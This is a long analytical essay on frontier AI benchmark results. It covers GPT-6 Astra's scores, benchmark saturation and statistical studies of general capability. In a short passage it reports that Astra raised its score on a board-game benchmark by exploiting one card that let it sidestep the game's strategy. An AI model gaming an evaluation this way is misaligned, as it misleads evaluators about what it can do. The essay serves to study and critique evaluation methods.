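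Astra leads 28 rows, but in eight of them the only other score belongs to OpenAI's own earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra leads 20 of the 26 rows that include another company's model. Claude Fable 5.1, which beat Astra on the broadest index in the table, appears in only 16 of those 26 rows, and Google's sole entry, Gemini 3.8 Flash, appears in only eight. Some of these gaps exist because Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 refused most of the questions on three life-science benchmarks, so OpenAI left both models out of those comparisons.

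Astra trails in these rows:

| Row | Astra | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61.2 | 65.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | 68.1 (Claude Opus 5) |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% (Claude Fable 5) |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.5% (Claude Fable 5) |

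The two FrontierCode losses are so small that they could easily be chance. Some of Astra's wins are just as small, such as its 74.1% against 73.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on DeepSWE, another programming benchmark. Astra lost more clearly on Humanity's Last Exam, where all three Claude models in that row beat it by more than six points.

Leading a benchmark is also much easier than saturating it. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out tasks through a computer's command line, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 57.9% to 55.8% but still fails more than 40% of the tasks. Astra had the best score in all six rows where it scored below 50%.

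### The scores near the ceiling

Astra scored 95% or more in nine rows.

| Benchmark | Task | Astra | Next-best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into attacks | 100% | 78.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| MRCR, shorter texts | Finding the right one of eight similar items in a very long text | 100% | 91.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzle environments | 99.9% | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
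| ARC-AGI-1 | Grid puzzles | 98.5% | 98.5% (Claude Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 90.2% (Claude Fable 5) |
| MRCR, longer texts | The same search in texts about twice as long | 96.3% | 73.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96.0% | 95.3% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| BenchCAD | Computer-aided design | 95.9% | 84.3% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
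| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder grid puzzles | 95.0% | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The 95% cut-off is arbitrary. Nine rows pass it, while eleven would pass at 90% and four at 98%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95% only on ARC-AGI-1, so Astra was a large step up by this measure. But the nine rows cover only six families of benchmark, because three are versions of ARC-AGI and two are the same search through long texts. ARC-AGI-3 would also miss the cut-off if scored at the 62.7% that ARC Prize measured with its standard harness.

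The three benchmarks that OpenAI says Astra "saturates" still separate the leading models well. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the closest to saturation. Nearly all the scores in its row of OpenAI's table are multiples of 1/41, so the test probably has 41 problems, of which Astra solved 40. One problem would then be worth 2.4 points, the same as the difference between the 87.8% that OpenAI first listed for Claude Fable 5 and the 90.2% in its later copy of the table. The fifth-best model scored 73.2%. With these numbers, the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues is about 0.18, which they class as low.

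GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and the best and fifth-best scores in OpenAI's table are 96.0% and 93.7%. Its saturation index is about 0.93, which is very high. ARC-AGI-1 also counts as saturated, since all five models in its row scored either 97.5% or 98.5%. OpenAI doesn't highlight either result in its announcement, presumably because every competitor can match them.

Astra saturates about six kinds of test in the loose sense of the word. Only two benchmarks in the table are clearly saturated in the stricter sense, and Astra shares the top place on both with several other models.

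### ExploitBench with recent vulnerabilities

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could partly reflect contamination, since researchers publish descriptions of software flaws and often the code to exploit them. OpenAI raised this concern and built a second version from 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all from June to August 2026, the three months before Astra's release. Astra scored 39.0% on this version.

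Testing on newer flaws controls for exposure to historical vulnerabilities, but it doesn't hold difficulty constant. OpenAI also warns that some of the newer flaws may not let an attacker run code of their choosing in the browser, which the benchmark requires. If only 12 of the 20 did, for example, the highest possible score would be 60%, and Astra would have achieved about two-thirds of that. The 61-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised.

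GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse on the new version, scoring 5.5%, or 11.5% when a step limit interfered less. Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the original benchmark and more than three times Sol's on the new one, which suggests that Astra's advantage didn't come only from remembering old flaws better. Astra also found and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities during the test.

New material doesn't always lower scores this much. OpenAI also ran Astra on SRE-Bench, a new test of whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts.

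### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman made his remark about an "AGI era" at the end of a briefing for reporters. He had been more tentative when discussing whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, saying "I think it might be about this model," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). NDTV quotes a firmer statement from him, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition of AGI.

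This was Brockman's personal opinion. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI isn't officially calling Astra AGI. The announcement comes closest to doing so when it quotes Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI, who describes the story as "end of one era, start of another". The quotation opens the section on science and mathematics, where Astra's record is strongest, and doesn't mention AGI.

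Gizmodo dismissed the episode as hype, saying OpenAI went as close as it could to declaring AGI without doing so. That may be right about the company's motives, but the model could still be very general. The news site EconoTimes raised a more useful objection in October 2026. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work and has its own benchmark for such work, GDPval, but it reported no GDPval score for Astra. The release table does include other professional tests, and Astra led with 59.3% on one of them, Agents' Last Exam, which consists of work with many steps. That is good evidence of progress at professional work, but also evidence that the model still could not do a good deal of it.

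Axios added that nobody yet knew how well Astra would handle such tasks outside demonstrations without making critical errors. No score in a release table can show this.

### The models of November 2026

Within eleven weeks both companies had released successors, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Fable 5.2 ranked first on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. GPT-6.2 Astra came second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

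The index is an average, and the order changes from test to test:

| Test | What it covers | Ahead | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Academic knowledge and reasoning | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics reasoning | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on a computer | GPT-6.2 Astra | All others tested |
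| AA-3D | Building interactive 3D scenes | GPT-6.2 Astra (1318) | Fable 5.2 (1271) |
| AA-Robotics | Planning and acting in the physical world | GPT-6.2 Astra (79) | Fable 5.2 (75) |

GPT-6.2 Astra also beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, at 5% of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, where judges assess a finished piece of work such as a report, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Gemini 4 didn't come first in any of these comparisons.

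No model leads on every benchmark, and even the top scores are often far below the ceiling. AA-Omniscience also measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly, and GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of them.

OpenAI's models have been persistently weaker at software engineering than at other tasks. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one overall index and separate indexes for particular fields. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the September Astra came first overall, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra made no progress on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index. It came first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields such as chip design, finance and law, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases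 on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. These three groups chose their tests separately and found much the same gap. OpenAI's September table is more favorable, with Astra leading on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE.

A new version can even score lower than the one before it. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Coding Agent Index, mainly because it scored 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software. Its answers left out key facts more often.

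The November result that best fits the original claim comes from RoboDojo, a benchmark in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. According to Anthropic's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Fable 5.2 beat the other general-purpose models that used the same harness, and also most, but not all, of the systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's skills extend to robotics tasks "on which it has never explicitly been trained", but it isn't clear whether RoboDojo is one of them. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, called the model "jagged AGI", which is a fair description of a system with such mixed results.

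Some of the Claude scores also don't come from one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. When the safeguards block a question, testers can let a second model answer. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 with this fallback on. OpenAI's September table lists Mythos's scores under Fable for two benchmarks, ScreenSpot-Pro and ExploitGym.

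Counting refusals as failures can sharply lower a model's score on one test while barely changing its average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the testing company Vals AI did this for the earlier Claude Fable 5, the model's overall score fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. Its GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. Fable 5's weights may well contain the knowledge to answer nearly all of the GPQA Diamond questions, but the product gets near the maximum score only with help from another model.

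### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Developers choose which benchmarks go into their tables, so a count based on one table depends on that choice. Akhtar and colleagues used a wider pool, starting with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers had published with their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They added others from frequently cited papers, then kept the 60 that used only text, had clear scoring rules and had recent scores for several models.

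Twenty-nine of them had a saturation index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. A few of the 29 may only have stagnated, but on most of them a leading model was probably close to the best score anyone had achieved. A single model could therefore be at or near the top of about two dozen well-known tests by the end of 2025. Several of its competitors could be too, so those tests were no longer useful for comparing them.

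Akhtar and colleagues favour age as the explanation for why some benchmarks last longer than others. In their sample, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference isn't statistically significant, but age had a more consistent effect in a regression that took other benchmark properties into account. The number of citations had no significant effect after they adjusted for age, so popularity alone doesn't seem to cause saturation.

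They also found that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Part of this follows from the formula. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 90%, the index is 0.83 with 100 questions but 0.16 with 10,000. This is reasonable, because a larger test can detect smaller differences between models, but it makes the finding weak evidence about whether larger benchmarks are harder for models to master.

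Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark makers should not rely on secrecy alone, which fits Karpathy's point about practice on similar problems. But their evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if private benchmarks saturated at half the rate of public ones, we would expect one of the four to be saturated instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

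Benchmarks that experts had written or selected held up better than crowdsourced ones of a similar age, but the two groups differed a lot in age overall, which makes the comparison hard to trust. Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI among the expert-made benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. If they mean the original version, it has since saturated, with scores between 97.5% and 98.5% in OpenAI's table. Good design may still have delayed its saturation by several years.

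### Why the current tests are never all saturated

Evaluators respond to saturation by changing the tests. The current Artificial Analysis index uses nine, while 14 others sit on its list of "legacy" evaluations. Besides GPQA Diamond, the list includes MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Several retired tests have direct successors in the index:

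| Retired | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions |
| CritPt | The harder 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt v2 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |

Saturation can't be the only reason for these changes. The best scores in OpenAI's September table were 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and 64.9% on the easier part of FrontierCode 1.1, so both tests still had plenty of room for improvement. Evaluators may also replace a test because its questions contain errors or because they now care about a different kind of work. But the replacements tend to be harder, and CritPt's problems were explicitly chosen for their difficulty.

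Selecting hard problems lowers scores even if the models stay the same. For example, a model that solved 60 of 70 problems would score 86% on the full set, but if all ten of its failures were among the hardest 40, it would score 75% on those 40.

Strict grading has a similar effect. In GDP.pdf, a test in the index with questions about long documents, an answer earns credit only if it meets every requirement on the grader's list. If a model meets each requirement 97% of the time, independently, and a typical task has 20 requirements, the model will pass only about 54% of the tasks. A model that gets nearly everything right can therefore score low, though a customer who needs a flawless document might still find the low score a better measure of the model.

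AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index, has no maximum score. It uses Elo ratings, in which a model gains points when its work beats another model's. If all models improved equally, the gaps between their ratings would stay the same.

These changes keep the index useful for ranking models, but they make it a poor record of progress. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on version 4.1.1. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 65 on version 5.0.1, even though Anthropic reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. The choice of tests can also eliminate one model's lead over another. Fable 5.1 was 4.5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on version 4.1.1, but a later comparison by Artificial Analysis, apparently using a different version of the index, scores both models at 53.

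AA-Robotics was still at version 0.1 in November, when the best model scored 79 on it, and Artificial Analysis was already adding harder tasks because the leading models could do most of the basic ones. No model is therefore likely ever to saturate every current test, however capable it becomes. Counting retired tests as well would let a new model add to its total by repeating what older models have already done. A fairer count would use a list of benchmarks chosen before the model's release and not changed afterwards.

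## Statistical studies of score tables

Counts of wins and saturated benchmarks use only the best scores in a table. Researchers can use all the scores to check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. If they do, the reason could be a single broad ability, which would also help with tasks outside the table. It could also be that developers prepare their models for each benchmark separately, which would not help with those other tasks.

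The usual measure of such a connection is correlation. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the order on one doesn't help predict the order on the other, and −1 if the orders are opposite. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It reported a median of 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in programming almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

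Part of this agreement is trivial. One of the benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises the whole table by giving each benchmark a weight and adding up each model's weighted scores. It uses the weights that make the models' totals vary as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Without that limit, larger weights would always increase the variation. These totals are the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on until none remains.

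If there are *K* benchmarks with equal spread, and every pair has the same correlation *r* of zero or more, the first component's share of the total variation is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

For five unrelated benchmarks this is 20%, the lowest possible share. For five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 it is 78%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No model has been tested on every benchmark, so a plain average would depend on which benchmarks each model was tested on. To avoid this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) "stitches" benchmarks together using models that were tested on several of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach to give each model a single score.

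The current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, estimates a capability *C* for every model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* for every benchmark, from the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−*α*(*C* − *D*)]).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise from there as capability increases. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope (0.21, compared with 0.08 for WeirdML).

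| Model's capability | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 166 | 84% | 99% |

The last row applies the formula to GPT-6 Astra's September index score. ARC-AGI goes from hard to saturated over a fairly narrow range of capability, while WeirdML can still distinguish between models whose capability is well above its difficulty level.

The index's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It is calculated only from benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 models with an index score. For each benchmark, the index uses a model's best result at any effort setting, the same mild selection that OpenAI makes in its table. It also scales up scores on benchmarks with known errors so that the highest achievable score counts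 as 100%. This correction can be large, because the first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 40% or more.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate their models. A highly specialised model may also get a low index score despite being excellent in its field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, which show some of the differences between fields that a single score leaves out. For example, a model might reach 160 in mathematics but only 155 overall.

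### General capability and "Claudiness"

When Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, its table of scores showed the model ahead on nineteen varied benchmarks. In response, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind the index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time.

The analysis included benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had several reasoning settings, the analysis used its highest score. The researchers transformed the scores so that a step from 98% to 99% counted for more than a step from 50% to 51%. Many scores were still missing, and PCA needs a complete table, so they filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores that the five models with the most similar results got on that benchmark, giving closer matches more weight. Filling gaps this way assumes that models with similar results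 on some tests have similar results on others, so it may make the shared component look stronger than it is.

The first component, which Epoch AI calls "General Capability", captured about half the variation, and its weights were all positive. Twelve benchmarks, including tests of programming, mathematics and games, carried 80% of the weight. Their individual weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. A model's position on this component is therefore close to its average score on a broad set of tests.

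To see which components were more than chance, the researchers ran PCA on random tables of the same shape. The first component was far larger than anything in the random tables and the second was borderline. The rest looked like noise. The largest weights in the second component were these:

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
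| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

A high score on this component means a model is better at acting on a computer, and worse at vision and mathematics, than its general level would suggest. The component was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. The lowest five included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component doesn't simply separate new models from old ones.

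One borderline component is weak evidence, but GPT-6 Astra's strength in mathematics and relative weakness in software engineering fit it fairly well.

The components that looked like noise may also contain real abilities. PCA can find an ability only if several benchmarks depend on it. If only one of the 39 benchmarks tested learning a new language, for example, differences between models in that ability would look much like random error.

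### Two explanations for the general component

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce such a table. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising that ability makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Developers improve each one separately because customers want models that can do many things.

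Both have precedents. AlphaGo played the board game Go at a superhuman level but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming with agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data seems better evidence, since a company that could improve everything at once would have less reason to buy data for one industry. However, that data could also be teaching models skills that carry over widely.

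### Five unrelated skills that rise together

A toy example shows how a general component can appear without any general ability. In it, 32 companies each release one model a year for five years. Five benchmarks test five unrelated skills, and every company has a separate team for each skill. Budgets grow every year, so the average score on each benchmark rises by 10 points a year, from 30 to 70.

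Within a year, each team scores either 5 points above or 5 points below the average. The 32 companies cover all 32 possible combinations of good and bad results, so a company's result in one skill doesn't predict its result in another.

Across all 160 models, each benchmark has a variance of 225, of which 200 comes from the yearly rise and 25 from differences between teams. The benchmarks share only the yearly rise, so the correlation between any two is 200/225, or 0.89. By the formula above, the first component has a 91% share, with equal positive weights on all five benchmarks. This pattern comes entirely from growing budgets, though it could be mistaken for strong evidence of general ability. Among models from any single year, the correlations are zero and the first component's share is 20%.

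Now suppose there is a general ability. The yearly averages are the same, but each model's ability puts it 4 points above or below the average on all five tests. Each test then independently adds or subtracts another 3 points. The spread within a year is the same as before, because 4² + 3² = 5².

| | Correlation, all years | First component, all years | Correlation, one year | First component, one year |
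|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate skills | 0.89 | 91% | 0 | 20% |
| One shared ability | 0.96 | 97% | 0.64 | 71% |

With all the years together, the two worlds look almost the same. They are easy to tell apart in models from the same year.

Real companies also differ in wealth. Suppose the skills are separate, but half the companies are rich enough to put all their teams 4 points above the average, while the other companies' teams are all 4 points below it. If each team's own luck adds or subtracts 3 points, the numbers are identical to those in the second row. Researchers would therefore have to compare models of the same date and similar budgets, perhaps using the computing power used in training as a rough measure of budget. But in the deep world, more computing power may be what raises the general ability, so adjusting for it would hide part of what researchers are looking for.

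A test that no company has prepared for avoids much of this difficulty. If the five skills are separate and a sixth benchmark tests another unrelated skill, its average score should stay flat over the five years, regardless of budgets. If one ability drives all the scores, the sixth should rise with the others. Developers can also run controlled experiments by training a model on one kind of task and measuring the effect on others.

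### What factor studies have found

Most academic studies of score tables use factor analysis, a method related to PCA that separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one. Psychologists developed it to study intelligence tests, where people who do well on one part tend to do well on the others.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), an early large study of language models, covered 591 models and 12 tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) gives the study's average correlation as 0.73. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their finding achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems. This is close to Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability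 to acquire it.

Later studies also found a dominant factor on newer tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one across ten widely used benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports one across six areas of creativity.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
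| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These shares are all higher than the half that Epoch AI found, but the studies used different methods, and a small set of similar tests tends to produce a larger share. Two of Krakauer's five benchmarks covered mathematics, and the other three covered programming, science and general knowledge. Epoch's table included videos, games and computer use.

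The number of factors also depends on the rule for which ones to keep. Zhu notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in a 2023 study of 29 models and 27 tasks, while Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. A finding of one factor therefore partly reflects the researchers' threshold, and may mean only that the other factors were too small to detect.

The creativity result shows how hard it is to tell what a factor measures. It kept a 77% share after adjustment for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so it doesn't reflect only that ability. But it could still reflect something else that newer and larger models have in common.

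### Removing the effects of date and size

Two of these studies removed the trend over time, which accounted for the whole first component in the toy example with separate skills. Krakauer predicted each benchmark score from the model's release date, then analysed how far the actual scores were above or below the predictions. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. If the five skills had been independent apart from the yearly trend, the share would have fallen to roughly 20%, or somewhat more by chance with so few models.

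Zhu did the same with a table from July 2026, in which 96 model configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for release date reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change was very wide, from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Some of the 96 configurations were the same model at different effort settings. With one row per model, the main factor's share was 90.2% before the adjustment and fell by 24.1 points.

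A large shared factor remains after the adjustment in both studies, so growing budgets over time can't be the whole explanation. Differences in budget between developers may still explain some of that factor. Zhu could check this only for 58 models with known training compute. Among these, adjusting for date alone reduced the main factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute reduced it by 9.3. Compute didn't explain the remaining factor in this sample, but it's a poor measure of what developers spend on specialised data.

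Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in older open models' scores on one public leaderboard was largely a stand-in for their number of weights. By Zhu's account, removing the effect of size reduced the average correlation on that leaderboard from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size contributes to several distinct capabilities, which in turn produce the scores. This model predicted results on held-out benchmarks better than a method that derived capabilities directly from the scores.

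This result doesn't fit neatly into either of Epoch's worlds. In the contingent world, developers would have to work on each skill individually, which isn't the case if a larger network gets better at many tasks without separate preparation for each. But increasing a network's size could improve many separate abilities at once, so a general component in the scores doesn't have to correspond to one mechanism inside the model.

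Krakauer stresses the same distinction, which psychologists have debated for over a century. A general factor can be a useful summary of people's test results even if no single capacity in the brain produces those results. For example, each test might draw on many small abilities, and scores on any two tests might correlate because the tests share some of those abilities.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80%, and then to 64% for models released from September 2024 onwards. The last figure comes from only four models, so one unusual model could have changed it greatly, and Krakauer treats it as provisional.

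Another of Krakauer's arguments for specialisation is weaker than it looks. After he removed the first component from the five-benchmark table, the remaining correlations were mostly negative and averaged −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of trade-offs between groups of skills. But the first component had nearly equal weights, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average. A model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others, and with five tests of equal spread, this alone produces an average correlation of −1/4. The correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks are more informative than the average. The two reasoning benchmarks, MATH and GPQA Diamond, still had a correlation of +0.59.

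Zhu also tested how much information is lost by reducing a model's scores to a single number. He hid one of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. For most purposes, one number is nearly as good as several at predicting scores on one more benchmark in the same table. This doesn't show that the number would predict scores on a task very different from all twelve.

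### Tests that nobody trained for

Epoch AI suggested testing the two explanations by checking whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual followed the general component. This is difficult because developers don't publish their training data, so nobody else knows what is unusual for a model.

The group has since built some tests of this kind. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) describes 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with a single best move. Epoch keeps the game secret to make it harder for developers to prepare. Epoch's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at these puzzles, even though developers seem unlikely to have trained them on the game after the initial training on text. On MirrorCode, where models rebuild large programs from scratch, they do nearly as well in rarely used programming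 languages as in common ones.

Both results count against the extreme contingent view, on which a skill improves only if someone pays to improve it. They are less informative about tasks far from what models have trained on. Models have probably read about the secret game, and practice at chess or other puzzles might help them play it. Rare programming languages also share most of their logic with common ones.

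The obscure board game Earthborne Rangers is further from ordinary training material. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the opening part of the game ten times and keeps notes. Its score is the number of objectives it completes, out of 21, in the better of its last two games. In early experiments, models scored well below an expert and hardly improved with practice. GPT-6 Astra then scored much higher, partly by exploiting one card that let it avoid much of the game's strategy. Epoch banned the card and tested Astra again. Leading models now score above the median human participant on average and occasionally match the best participant.

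It is hard to see who would have paid for this skill directly, so the improvement suggests that some abilities carried over from other training. These abilities may be fairly specific, such as following long rulebooks and planning many moves ahead, which are both useful in commercial work. One would expect a rise on this test in the deep world, but the rise is also compatible with a few dozen separate skills that each apply to many tasks.

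In August 2026, Epoch AI still listed the cause of the correlations as an open question. One proposed explanation is that the index mainly reflects how long a text a model can work with while still reasoning coherently. Another clue is that the index closely tracked the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR, until that measure saturated. If the index mainly measures either of these abilities, the general component might be something less mysterious than intelligence but still useful on many unfamiliar tasks.

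### Rating what each task demands

The results of factor analysis depend on which models and benchmarks are in the table, and the factors can be hard to interpret. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead use their ADeLe method to rate how much each question demands of particular abilities. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

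ADeLe has 18 demand scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it requires. Levels run from 0, for no demand, to "5+", and written instructions with examples define each level. A question about a story in which someone has a false belief about where an object is might be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

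A language model applies these instructions, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. The model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales, which gave 289,944 ratings. The researchers ran 15 language models on the questions, plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale, and summarised each curve as an ability level. This method may also provide the common scale of difficulty that the generality metric needs. Hernández-Orallo worked on both the method and the metric.

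Suppose a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability is two levels too low on the second scale, an explanation that an average score can't provide.

Many benchmarks turned out to be poor measures of the abilities they name. Some tested an ability over too narrow a range of levels. If every question on a reasoning test requires level 2, for instance, the test can't distinguish a level 3 model from a level 5 one. Others also required abilities their designers hadn't claimed to measure. A model might fail a reasoning question because it lacks specialised knowledge, or fail an arithmetic question made up of ten easy sums because it gets one wrong.

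These hidden demands are another possible reason scores correlate. If a law test and a science test both depend heavily on careful reading, a model that reads better will improve on both, even if it learns no law or science. The correlation would then come partly from how people write benchmarks. Careful reading is widely useful, so the improvement is real, but it's narrower than the list of subjects suggests.

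The ability profiles are also evidence against a single ability that determines everything. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason step by step improved logical and quantitative reasoning, abstraction and, more surprisingly, social understanding. The models in the study are now old, so their ability levels are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra's, but the finding that different methods improve different abilities may well still hold.

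Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to predict its results on new questions. Each program was trained on the demand ratings of questions and the model's past successes and failures on them. These programs predicted individual results better than programs that worked directly from the questions' wording, including a language model fine-tuned for the purpose. Their advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks absent from their training data.

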